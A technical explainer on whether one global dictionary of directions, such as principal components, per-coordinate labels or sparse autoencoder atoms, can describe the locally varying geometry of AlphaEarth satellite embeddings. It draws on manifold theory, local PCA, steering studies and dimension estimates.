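# Can one global dictionary describe an embedding space whose local geometry varies?

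## Background: embeddings, manifolds and dictionaries

A trained AI model converts each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To interpret these numbers, researchers often use a dictionary, which is a fixed list of directions, each with its own meaning. AlphaEarth is a Google model that condenses a year of satellite data about a small patch of land into 64 numbers. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) measured how those numbers vary across the United States and concluded in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* that "a single global dictionary cannot describe local variation". This matters to interpretability, the study of what models learn and how they use it, because researchers usually work out what a direction means from some examples and then read it the same way for every input. If the meaning changes between regions of the embedding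 space, a label that is right where someone tested it may be wrong elsewhere, and so may any monitoring tool that relies on it.

### Embeddings and AlphaEarth

An embedding is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to an input. Sixty-four numbers fix a point in a 64-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Training tends to place similar inputs near each other, so a user can find places that resemble a given wetland by looking up the points nearest to its embedding. Researchers usually call the vector an activation when it comes from an inner layer of a model, but the geometry is the same.

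Directions in the space can also carry meaning. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", which suggests that a fixed offset represents a change of gender. The pattern is less reliable than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

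*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) presents an embedding model designed to produce one 64-number vector per year for each 10-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface. The model takes in optical images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites and radar images from Sentinel-1. During training, small decoder networks receive a vector and a date and learn to reproduce what a given instrument recorded around that date. The targets include the input images, elevation, laser measurements of canopy height, monthly climate records and land-cover maps. The decoders work from a slightly randomised copy of the vector, which pushes the model to give neighbouring vectors similar content.

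Reconstruction is the largest of four terms in the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = a\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + b\,L_{\text{uniformity}} + c\,L_{\text{consistency}} + d\,L_{\text{text}}$$

Brown and colleagues set a to 1, b to 0.05 and c to 0.02. The consistency term penalises the model when its vector for a place changes because some images are missing. The text term pulls the vector towards embeddings of Wikipedia articles and species records from the same location.

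The uniformity term relates most directly to geometry. Every AlphaEarth vector has length 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions, written S^63 because the surface itself has 63 dimensions. To spread the vectors over the sphere, training pairs each vector u with another vector u′ from the same batch and penalises |u · u′|, the absolute value of their dot product. Because the vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so an even spread gives small values, while a collapse of all the vectors onto one point gives 1.

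Brown and colleagues point out that a small value is necessary but not sufficient for an even spread. Vectors bunched tightly around 64 perpendicular axes would average about 0.016, lower than the roughly 0.10 of a perfectly even spread. The training objective therefore does not guarantee that the finished vectors fill the sphere.

The vectors that researchers download differ slightly from those in the paper. According to Google's dataset page, the downloads come from version 2.1 of the model, while Brown and colleagues evaluated version 2.0. Version 2.1 had about 10.1 million training sequences instead of 8.4 million, and its training targets also included a US crop map. Google reports no notable change in performance.

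### Manifolds and tangent spaces

A thousand photographs of a cup on a turntable each have millions of pixel values, but a single number, the angle of the turntable, determines all of them. The photographs therefore lie along a closed curve in the space of possible images. The manifold hypothesis generalises this example. In the version that Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give in *Representation Learning*, real-world data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension. Points may lie slightly off the surface, and there may be several disconnected surfaces with different numbers of dimensions.

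*Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the manifold hypothesis, one about a single dataset and one about real-world data in general. Only the claim about a single dataset matters for AlphaEarth, and it is still an assumption. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a study of language models, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations satisfy it.

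A curved surface looks flat from close up, which is why a street map can ignore the curvature of the Earth. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best matches the manifold near that point. *A Mean Curvature Approach to Boundary Detection* (2026) calls it the "best linear approximation". The tangent space is the same everywhere on a flat manifold, but on a curved one it turns as the point moves. On a circle of radius 1 around the origin, for example, the tangent line is vertical at (1, 0) and horizontal at (0, 1). The directions of variation at these two points differ by 90 degrees, although the same x and y coordinates describe both points exactly.

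AlphaEarth's vectors have unit length, so they lie on a sphere. Because a sphere contains no straight line segments, the vectors cannot lie along a flat surface, and their tangent spaces must turn to some degree regardless of what the model has learned about land. The amount of turning has to be measured.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Researchers have long used it to study neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) mentions a 1991 study in which Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

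Four points in the plane are enough to show the procedure: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The first step is to subtract the mean, which here is already (0, 0). The second is to compute the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of the two coordinates elsewhere:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 2\\ 2 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

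The third step is to find the two eigenvectors of C, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The direction (0.71, 0.71), along the rising diagonal, has eigenvalue 4.5, and the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71) has eigenvalue 0.5. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its direction. The rising diagonal is therefore the first principal component, or PC1, and it accounts for 4.5 of the total variance of 5, or 90%.

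PCA also compresses data. Keeping only PC1 replaces (2, 1) with (1.5, 1.5), the nearest point on the diagonal, 0.71 away. Of all lines through the mean, the diagonal gives the smallest total squared error for the four points. Meilă and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, define PCA by this property, as a search for the flat subspace from which the data can be rebuilt with the least error.

The same four points form two pairs, one at the upper right and one at the lower left, and PC1 mostly reflects the gap between the pairs. Within the upper pair, the step from (2, 1) to (1, 2) runs along the falling diagonal, perpendicular to PC1, and the lower pair varies along the same diagonal. So the main direction of local variation can be perpendicular to the main global direction even when nothing is curved and the local direction is the same in every neighbourhood.

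PCA compresses real AlphaEarth vectors well. In the cropland data of *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), the first three components hold about 57% of the variance, compared with about 5% for three arbitrary coordinates. If the vectors were spread evenly over the sphere, the first three components would also hold about 5%. Cropland tiles sample only some landscapes, so this does not show how the vectors are spread worldwide, but Rahman and colleagues also found clearly uneven variance across the contiguous United States.

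### Concepts as directions

PCA finds directions of high variance, but these need not correspond to concepts a person would recognise. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a fixed direction in its activation space. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the idea.

"Linear" covers several properties at once, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists. A simple linear classifier, or probe, can read a concept off the vector. Adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the vector can change the model's output accordingly. And the vector as a whole is a sum of concept directions in varying amounts:

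$$v = \sum_i \beta_i(v)\, d_i$$

The amounts β_i(v) depend on the input v, but the directions d_i are the same for every input. A researcher can therefore label each d_i once and reuse the label everywhere. A claim that the local geometry rotates calls these fixed directions into question.

The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples. A survey by Lee and colleagues lists language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and others that place numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because one good direction satisfies it.

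Whether a probe finds a direction for a concept also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. The survey describes 2023 work in which Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned Othello from records of moves. Probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99% in one of the middle layers. A probe's failure on one definition is therefore weak evidence that a network has no direction for the underlying information.

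### Sparse autoencoders

If vectors are sums of concept directions, the practical problem is to recover those directions from the vectors alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. Barez and colleagues trace the method to sparse coding and dictionary learning, which go back to the 1990s.

In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues, an SAE takes a vector x of dimension d and computes

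$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies x by a learned matrix W and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function), which leaves a code z of c non-negative numbers. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the rows of D. Each row is an atom, a direction of length 1, and the code says how much of each atom to use. The full set of rows is the dictionary. Usually c is several times larger than d, so the list has more directions than the space has dimensions. Training adjusts W and D to solve

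$$\min_{W,\,D}\ \lVert x - zD\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z\rVert_0 \le k$$

averaged over many vectors, where ‖z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of z. Some versions replace the hard limit with a penalty on dense codes. Without any such restriction a long dictionary could rebuild the data in endless ways, most of them meaningless to a human reader.

Suppose the dictionary has four atoms, each pointing from the origin at one of the four points in the PCA example, and each vector may use only one atom (k = 1). The atom for (2, 1) is (0.89, 0.45), its code is 2.24, and the reconstruction is exact. An encoder can compute this code if the atom's column of W is (1.49, −0.75), which gives 2.24 for (2, 1) and zero for the other three points after the ReLU. PCA with one component left an error of 0.71 at every point. Both methods use one number per point, but the SAE also has to record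 which atom the number belongs to, and its dictionary is four times as long.

### What "dictionary" means

A global basis is one fixed set of axes used for every vector, with no more axes than the space has dimensions. The global principal components are an example. A dimension dictionary is a table that gives each raw coordinate of the embedding one meaning, such as temperature or vegetation. A sparse dictionary is a fixed and usually much longer list of atoms, and each vector uses only a few of them.

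Rahman (2026) presents the dimension dictionary for AlphaEarth in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*. Rahman compared each of the 64 coordinates, named A00 to A63, with 26 environmental variables and recorded the best match under three methods. Coordinate A57, for example, has a rank correlation of 0.78 with precipitation. Google cautions against such readings in its documentation, which describes the coordinates as "not independently interpretable".

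Later evidence partly supports each side. In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), a study of farmland, coordinate A38 is the best single match for both a moisture index and a bare-soil index, with correlations of around 0.7 in absolute value. A linear model on the whole vector does much better, explaining more than 90% of the variance in each index. The embedding clearly contains the physical information, but spreads it across multiple coordinates. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) likewise finds no working consensus on which coordinates correspond to which variables.

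The atoms of a sparse dictionary need not align with the raw coordinates. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and on Tessera, a similar model with 128-number vectors. On a tile of Iowa farmland, one raw Tessera coordinate separated crops well but had no single meaning: 93% of the pixels with the lowest values were corn, and 68% of those with the highest were developed land. One atom from a dictionary of 1,024 was a better label, since 91% of the pixels that used it were corn, compared with 45% of the whole tile. But Young and Keshav trained a separate dictionary for each region, so this result does not show that one dictionary can describe the whole planet.

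Rahman and colleagues used "global dictionary" to mean the global principal components and the meanings listed for them in Rahman's table. They tested whether those components also describe the variation within small neighbourhoods, and they did not use a sparse dictionary. The difference matters because sparse coding can select a different subset of its fixed directions to model the tangent space at each point, as Bengio and colleagues observed in 2012, while a short list of axes cannot adapt in this way.

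## What it would mean for one dictionary to describe a whole space

Rahman and colleagues tested whether the global principal components also describe local variation. If they do, "a single global dictionary suffices"; if not, a direction has to be interpreted differently in different parts of the space. Whether one dictionary suffices depends largely on what "describe" means, because people want at least four different things from a dictionary, and it can provide some of them without the others.

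### Four demands on a dictionary

Let d₁, d₂, … be the dictionary entries, and let z₁, z₂, … be their weights for a vector x.

- Spanning: every vector x equals some weighted sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with no limit on how many weights are non-zero.
- Sparse reconstruction: every vector is close to such a sum with at most k non-zero weights, where k is small.
- Fixed meaning: a large weight on an entry indicates the same property of the input wherever the vector lies.
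- Fixed effect: adding a multiple of an entry to a vector changes the same property, in the same direction, wherever the vector lies.

A dictionary used for compression only has to span the space and reconstruct each embedding from a few of its directions. If it is used for labelling, each direction must mean the same thing throughout the space. If it is used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, each direction must have the same effect throughout the space.

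Spanning is easy. Any 64 linearly independent directions span a 64-dimensional space, so AlphaEarth's raw coordinates do, and so would 64 directions drawn at random. The rest of the list still depends on spanning because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE can rebuild only vectors that lie in the span of its decoder.

A dictionary can span a space without representing its vectors sparsely. Suppose every data vector in a plane lies on one of two axes, such as (3, 0) or (0, 2). A dictionary with one horizontal and one vertical unit vector can rebuild each data vector from a single entry. If both entries turn by 45 degrees, they still span the plane, but rebuilding (3, 0) now takes both, each with a coefficient of magnitude 2.12. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this kind of rotation to explain why PCA cannot find a sparse dictionary.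 Rotating the chosen axes within their subspace generally destroys sparsity but does not change the reconstruction error that PCA minimises.

A dictionary that spans the whole space can also have elements without fixed meanings. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 coordinates, or neurons, of sentence embeddings from the language model BERT. They collected the ten sentences with the highest values on a neuron and looked for a common pattern. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Over four datasets, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron in the study.

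The study's explanation is partly geometric. The four datasets occupy different regions of the embedding space, and nearby sentences resemble one another, so the top ten sentences from each dataset share a pattern that has little to do with the neuron. A "dataset-level concept" is the study's term for a direction that has a meaning only in the region where one dataset lies. The sample was small (25 neurons) and did not include SAE atoms, but the study shows how a convincing label can fail outside the region where it was tested.

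An atom can also have a fixed meaning without a fixed effect, or a fixed effect without a fixed meaning. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave SAE atoms from Google's Gemma 2 language models two scores. The input score measured whether an atom's associated words matched the words that activated it, and the output score measured whether amplifying the atom made the model produce those associated words. One atom responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it further made the model repeat the word "school". Another atom had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of 0. Amplifying it at the right strength made the model produce fluent sentences about hair, although hair words were not its strongest activators. Few atoms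 scored high on both.

Even a direction that works on average may not have the same effect on every input. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added learned directions to a model's activations and found that the net effect was as intended for all seven types of prompt they used, but the effect on individual inputs was often the opposite. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures mainly to training examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions, rather than to variation in the size of those differences.

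One might hope that a very accurate reconstruction would at least secure a fixed effect. Vigouroux, Drumetz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Data Manifold Geometry through Geometric Properties*, give a counterexample that fits on one line. The data fill a flat square, the encoder leaves each point z = (z₁, z₂) unchanged, and the decoder is

$$D_\varepsilon(z) = z + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\,\bigl(\tanh(z_2/\varepsilon),\ \tanh(z_1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

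The added term is never longer than ε, so a small enough ε makes the reconstruction as accurate as we like. But the term changes steeply near the centre, where raising z₁ moves the output in the direction (1, 0.71), about 35 degrees from horizontal. Far from the centre, raising z₁ moves the output horizontally. Making ε smaller reduces the reconstruction error and shrinks the region where the direction is tilted, but it doesn't reduce the 35-degree tilt.

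Vigouroux and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained autoencoders. They measured whether a step along one learned coordinate changed that coordinate at a constant rate and left the others alone, with 0 as a perfect score. On the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the autoencoder recovered the tangent planes to within 0.03 degrees, but its error on this measure averaged 0.91 and varied widely. On a wavy surface the error was practically zero. So a step's effect can be inconsistent even when reconstruction is good, though it isn't always.

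### The argument for a negative answer

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the conclusion of Rahman and colleagues seems to be this:

1. The main directions of local variation differ from place to place.
2. A dictionary describes local variation only if its entries line up with those directions.
3. The entries of a dictionary are the same everywhere.
4. Therefore no single dictionary describes local variation everywhere.

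Rahman and colleagues offer two main measurements as evidence that local directions differ. The absolute cosine of the angle between the local and global PC1 averaged 0.17, compared with about 0.125 expected for unrelated directions. The angle between neighbouring tangent spaces exceeded 60 degrees at 84% of sampled places.

The alignment figure is weaker support than it looks, because it compares each neighbourhood with the whole space rather than with other neighbourhoods. In the four-point PCA example, both pairs varied along the same direction, yet that direction's alignment with the global PC1 was zero. Alignment can also be low when the global list already contains the right direction. If a neighbourhood's main direction were exactly the seventh global component, its alignment with PC1 would be zero. Rahman and colleagues also compared the second components, but they did not measure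 how much local variation the leading global components together account for. The tangent-space angles are more direct evidence about the premise, if the tangent-space estimates are sound.

If the local directions differ, the entries of a short dictionary must line up with them to capture the local variation. For example, suppose a dictionary has three global components and a neighbourhood varies only in a direction perpendicular to all three. Every place in the neighbourhood then receives the same three numbers, and the dictionary misses the local variation entirely. Using all 64 components loses nothing, but expressing one local direction may take most of them, and the labels on the individual components then explain little.

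A long list avoids this because sparse coding can select different entries at each place, and the unused ones can point in any direction. Rahman and colleagues do something similar when they profile regions of the United States. They list coordinates A59, A15 and A27 as the most important in the Great Plains, and A48, A18 and A11 in the Pacific Northwest. These profiles show that the list of 64 coordinates can stay fixed while the selection changes from region to region. They don't prove that selecting from the raw coordinates works well, since Rahman and colleagues caution that a coordinate such as A59 is not a clean measure of temperature on its own.

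The conclusion therefore also requires that the dictionary be too small to contain a suitable subset of atoms for every place. That is plausible for a handful of principal components, but for a dictionary of thousands of atoms it is an empirical question that depends on how many different local orientations the data contain. Two simple cases help show how curvature is involved.

### A circle: turning tangents, two fixed axes

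Place the days of the year around a circle of radius 1, with 1 January at (1, 0) and the year running anticlockwise. The day at angle t sits at

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t), \qquad \text{with tangent direction}\quad (-\sin t,\ \cos t)$$

Over a year the tangent turns through every angle, but every point and every tangent direction is a combination of the same two fixed axes. A dictionary containing those axes therefore meets the spanning demand despite the rotation.

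A direction does not have a fixed effect on this circle, at least if the property of interest is the date. In early April, at (0, 1), adding 0.1 to the horizontal coordinate moves the nearest point on the circle back by about six days. In early October, at (0, −1), the same step moves it forward by about six days. On 1 January, the step leads to (1.1, 0), which is off the circle, and the date does not change. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single SAE atoms is brittle for a similar reason, because if an atom points along one patch of a curved manifold, moving along it elsewhere takes the vector off the manifold.

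The horizontal axis has a fixed meaning, though. Its value measures closeness to 1 January throughout the year, and the step of 0.1 moves both the April day and the October day closer to that date. Whether an axis has a fixed effect therefore depends partly on which property is measured. If an experiment finds no consistent effect on one named property, the axis may still have a consistent effect on another.

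The two axes don't make the reconstruction sparse, since nearly every day needs both. A dictionary that may use only one entry per day needs many entries, each close to a short stretch of the year. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs can slightly lower their training loss by covering a circle with extra entries in this way. Each entry would have a label like "mid-March", and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a description of one entry may identify a local region without characterising the whole curve.

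The circle is an easy case because it lies in a plane. A curve in 64 dimensions could turn gradually through all of them, and then no short list of axes would span it. The number of axes needed to span the data depends on the smallest flat space that contains it, and the total amount of turning is a poor guide to that number.

### Flat pieces: no curvature, and a few axes still fail

Now take three straight lines through the origin of a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and spread the data evenly and equally along all three. Apart from the crossing point, nothing turns: the tangent is constant along each line. But global PCA finds no preferred direction, since every direction in the plane holds exactly half of the variance. A single axis therefore loses half of the variance whichever way it points. A dictionary with one entry per line rebuilds every point exactly from one number. (An SAE would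 need six atoms, because its weights cannot be negative.)

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* gives the general construction. Let the data lie in K flat subspaces through the origin, each of dimension d, and let the columns of the matrix U_k be d perpendicular axes for subspace k. Placing these matrices side by side produces one dictionary:

$$U = [\,U_1 \;\; U_2 \;\; \cdots \;\; U_K\,], \qquad x = Uz$$

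Only one block of d weights in z is non-zero for each vector. With 50 planes in a 64-dimensional space, the dictionary has 100 entries and each vector uses at most two. If the planes have unrelated orientations, fewer than 64 axes cannot fully cover them all, and with a full set of 64, a single vector would usually need most of the axes. *Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling* (2007) gives the general result that l subspaces of dimension n need at most l × n entries, with each vector using at most n. If the data lie only near the subspaces, the same number of entries keeps the total error within the corresponding tolerance.

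In this example, one dictionary with fixed entries describes every piece, even though the local directions differ from piece to piece. The premise that all entries have to line up is therefore false. It also matters little that AlphaEarth's vectors have length 1. A plane through the origin cuts the unit sphere in a circle, so data on 50 such circles would be curved everywhere, but the same 100 entries would still rebuild the data.

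The construction does not give the directions meaning. Within each plane, any two perpendicular directions work equally well, so the geometry does not determine which pair to label. Bhalla and colleagues mention this freedom as one reason why two SAE training runs on the same activations may produce different atoms. Each set of atoms can validly describe the same subspace, but a single atom inspected alone may suggest a meaning that is not there.

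### The hairy ball theorem

Topology seems to offer a more conclusive reason to answer no. East and north are perpendicular tangent directions everywhere on the Earth's surface except at the poles, where "east" has no meaning. The hairy ball theorem, as cited in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022), states that every vector field on the ordinary sphere, meaning a continuous choice of one tangent arrow per point, has length zero somewhere. It follows that no continuous choice of two independent tangent axes can cover the whole sphere.

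The circle does not have this problem, because an anticlockwise arrow gives a tangent direction at every point. *Learning in the Transverse Subspace* (2026) states that, apart from the zero-dimensional case, a complete set of tangent axes can vary smoothly only over spheres of dimension 1, 3 and 7. On the ordinary sphere, choosing different axes can move or reshape the set of bad points but cannot remove it. AlphaEarth's sphere has 63 dimensions, so a complete set of axes cannot vary smoothly over it either.

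Vigouroux and colleagues observed the obstacle in a trained model. Their method learns vector fields meant to serve as coordinate directions over an entire manifold, and they applied it to the ordinary sphere knowing that no such coordinates exist. The learned fields stayed within about one degree of the true tangent planes on average. They gave two usable directions over most of the surface but degenerated near the poles.

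The theorem rules out one kind of dictionary, a single set of local axes that turns smoothly with the surface and is complete at every point. Such axes can still be complete almost everywhere. Vigouroux and colleagues cite results showing that any smooth manifold has tangent fields that are independent except on a set of measure zero, which for the sphere can be a single point. They suggest extending their method to an atlas of overlapping local coordinate systems, which would avoid this gap.

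The lack of a smoothly varying set of axes across the whole sphere does not prevent a dictionary from spanning the space or reconstructing points sparsely. Three fixed axes can represent every point on an ordinary sphere exactly, along with every direction in its tangent planes. A sparse dictionary does not need a smoothly turning frame either, since the weight on one atom can fade to zero while another takes over. It is also unclear whether the obstacle applies to AlphaEarth's data at all. A sphere with one point removed has a complete, smoothly varying set of axes, and Rahman and colleagues estimate that the embeddings vary locally in only about 10 dimensions, so they do not fill the 63-dimensional sphere. Whether the obstacle applies depends on the topology of the surface the embeddings occupy, which measurements of dimension and angle do not reveal.

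*Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (2021) proves a related limit on fixed effect. It considers encoders meant to keep a transformation of an image, such as a rotation by fixed steps, in a separate part of the vector. No continuous and invertible encoder can do this for a finite group of transformations acting on all possible images. Such an encoder fails near symmetric images, because the transformation leaves them unchanged.

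### Dictionaries of functions

The remaining premise is that a dictionary's entries are the same everywhere. This is true of principal components and SAE atoms, which are fixed directions, but an entry can also be a function of position. In the example of the year, the obvious such function is the date. Its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest, is (−sin t, cos t), the tangent to the circle. The entry stays the same all year while its direction turns with the curve, so its meaning and effect are both fixed.

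The one exception is New Year, when the date jumps from 31 December back to 1 January. No function works everywhere on a closed circle, because a smooth function must reach a highest value somewhere, where its gradient along the circle is zero. *Dictionary-based Manifold Learning* (Zhang, Koelle and Meilă, 2023) therefore requires its functions to work only at almost every point.

Their method, TSLasso, starts from a list of p candidate functions that a scientist supplies, and looks for d of them that can serve as coordinates on a d-dimensional manifold. At each of a sample of points, it estimates the tangent space with a weighted form of local PCA. It then computes the gradient of every candidate and keeps only the part that lies in the tangent space. For point i these projected gradients form a d × p matrix X_i, and the method minimises

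$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert I_d - X_iB_i\rVert_F^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{dn}}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\lVert B_{\cdot j}\rVert_2$$

The matrix B_i combines the gradients at point i into d tangent axes, and the first term is zero when the combination reproduces those axes exactly. The second term groups the coefficients of function j over all n points, so a function tends to be either kept or dropped at all of them together. Raising λ leaves fewer functions, and the search stops when d remain. Zhang and colleagues prove that rotating the local PCA axes at any point leaves the selection unchanged. Tangent spaces that turn from point to point are therefore not an obstacle, provided that the same few functions vary along them.

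Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated molecules, using 50,000 configurations of each in a 50-dimensional space. The candidates were torsions, the angles by which parts of a molecule twist around its bonds. For toluene, whose configurations form a one-dimensional manifold, all 25 runs selected one of the six torsions of the methyl group, whose twisting chemists already knew governs the molecule's shape. For ethanol, all 25 runs selected the same two of 12 candidates, one for each of the two bonds that matter. Each run needed tangent spaces at only 100 points.

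These cases are favourable because the number of dimensions was known, the candidates had computable gradients, and chemists had good reason to expect torsions to matter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because it needs an expert's list of candidates and has difficulty with functions whose gradients are nearly parallel. For AlphaEarth, the candidates might be formulas that predict elevation or rainfall from the 64 numbers.

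If we treat dictionary entries as functions, a local direction that rotates from place to place does not by itself show that an entry has lost its meaning. Rahman and colleagues fitted a linear formula for elevation to AlphaEarth embeddings across the contiguous United States, and it explained 98% of the variance. When they refitted it on 100 neighbouring places at a time, the new directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with the global one. A single fixed formula could produce this gap, because the data in a small neighbourhood vary only along the local tangent space, and a local fit can recover only the part of the global direction that lies in that space. If the tangent space has 10 dimensions and a random orientation among 64, the expected similarity is about √(10/64), or 0.40. Rainfall is harder to explain this way, since its similarity was 0.14. A formula that does well across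 a country may also owe its success to differences between regions and still be poor within one.

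## Local PCA and local dimension

Any claim that tangent spaces rotate depends on estimating, from a finite sample, the directions in which the data vary around a point and the number of those directions. Local PCA estimates the directions, and there are several ways to estimate the number. All of these methods are sensitive to how many neighbours the researcher includes.

### The procedure

Local PCA applies ordinary PCA to the neighbourhood of one point:

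1. Choose a point and find its k nearest neighbours.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean from each neighbour.
3. Find the principal components of the centred neighbours.
4. Keep the first d components. They span the estimated tangent space.

Zhang and colleagues use a version of local PCA that gives closer neighbours more weight. They take every point within a fixed radius, assign it a Gaussian weight that falls with distance, and use the weights in both the mean and the covariance. They report that Gaussian weights gave better tangent spaces in practice.

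The procedure does not determine d. Some researchers keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%, and others first estimate the dimension separately. If d is too large, the estimated tangent space includes noise directions that vary at random between neighbourhoods, which can make the tangent space appear to rotate. The number of neighbours also limits d, since k centred points span at most k − 1 directions.

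### Choosing the neighbourhood size

A noisy circle shows what goes wrong when a neighbourhood is too small or too large. Suppose the data lie around a circle of radius 1, with random errors of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. Apply PCA to a stretch of arc that extends a distance r to either side of its midpoint. If r is fairly small, the variances are roughly

$$\text{along the tangent: } \frac{r^2}{3}+0.01, \qquad \text{across it: } \frac{r^4}{45}+0.01$$

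With r = 0.05, the variances along the tangent and the normal are 0.011 and 0.010, so a modest sample could easily rank them in the wrong order. With r = 0.5, they are about 0.09 and 0.011, and the tangent direction is obvious. Over the whole circle, both variances are 0.51, so PCA finds no preferred direction.

Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, derived a general version of this trade-off. They bound the error in the estimated tangent space for a d-dimensional surface in D dimensions with noise level σ. In simplified form, the bound is a fraction with the denominator

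$$\delta = s - \frac{\mathcal{K}s^2}{2(d+4)} - q\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{with}\quad s=\frac{r^2}{d+2},\quad q=\sqrt{D-d}+\sqrt{d}$$

The first term is the spread of the data along the surface, the second is the effect of curvature, and the third is the effect of noise. 𝒦 grows with the square of the curvature. When δ is close to zero, the bound is too loose to be useful, which happens at small radii because of noise and at large radii because of curvature. At radii in between, extra points tighten the bound, since the numerator shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number.

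The best radius depends on the local curvature, so a single neighborhood size k for a whole dataset is likely to be wrong in places. Kaslovsky and Meyer illustrate this with a noisy two-dimensional surface. A small fixed radius gave randomly oriented planes, and a large one gave tilted planes where the surface bends. A radius fitted to each point worked everywhere except in a small region of very high curvature.

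Sometimes no radius works. For δ to be positive at any radius, the noise and curvature must satisfy

$$\mathcal{K}\sigma^2 < \frac{d+4}{2q}$$

For a 10-dimensional surface in 64 dimensions with the same curvature in every direction, the noise in each coordinate would have to be below about 2.5% of the radius of curvature.

One way to look for a suitable radius is multiscale PCA, which repeats local PCA at many radii. Kaslovsky and Meyer mention parallel work on it by Maggioni and coauthors. Eigenvalues along the surface grow as r², those from curvature grow as r⁴, and those from noise stay roughly constant. (The corresponding singular values for the surface and curvature grow as r and r².) A plot of the eigenvalues against r can therefore show the radius at which the surface becomes distinguishable from the noise and the radius at which its curvature becomes noticeable.

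### The participation ratio

The participation ratio turns the PCA variances λ₁, λ₂, … into an effective number of dimensions:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. The four points used earlier to illustrate PCA had variances of 4.5 and 0.5, which give a ratio of 25/20.5, or 1.22. On the noisy circle, the ratio is 2.0 for the shortest stretch, about 1.2 for the middle one and 2.0 for the whole circle. A value of 2 can therefore come from noise or from curvature.

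The participation ratio does not require the data to lie on a manifold. But it measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions, not how many directions a point can move in. If points fill a long, thin ellipse, their participation ratio is close to 1, even though each point can move in two directions.

Small samples make the ratio too low, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show. If the researcher has every coordinate of each vector, their approximation for P sampled points reduces to

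$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

It assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that both P and the true ratio are large. With 100 points, a cloud that spreads equally across all 64 dimensions would have a measured ratio of only about 39, and a true ratio of 10 would be measured as about 9. So sample size causes some of the gap between a global ratio computed from thousands of points and local ratios computed from 100 points each.

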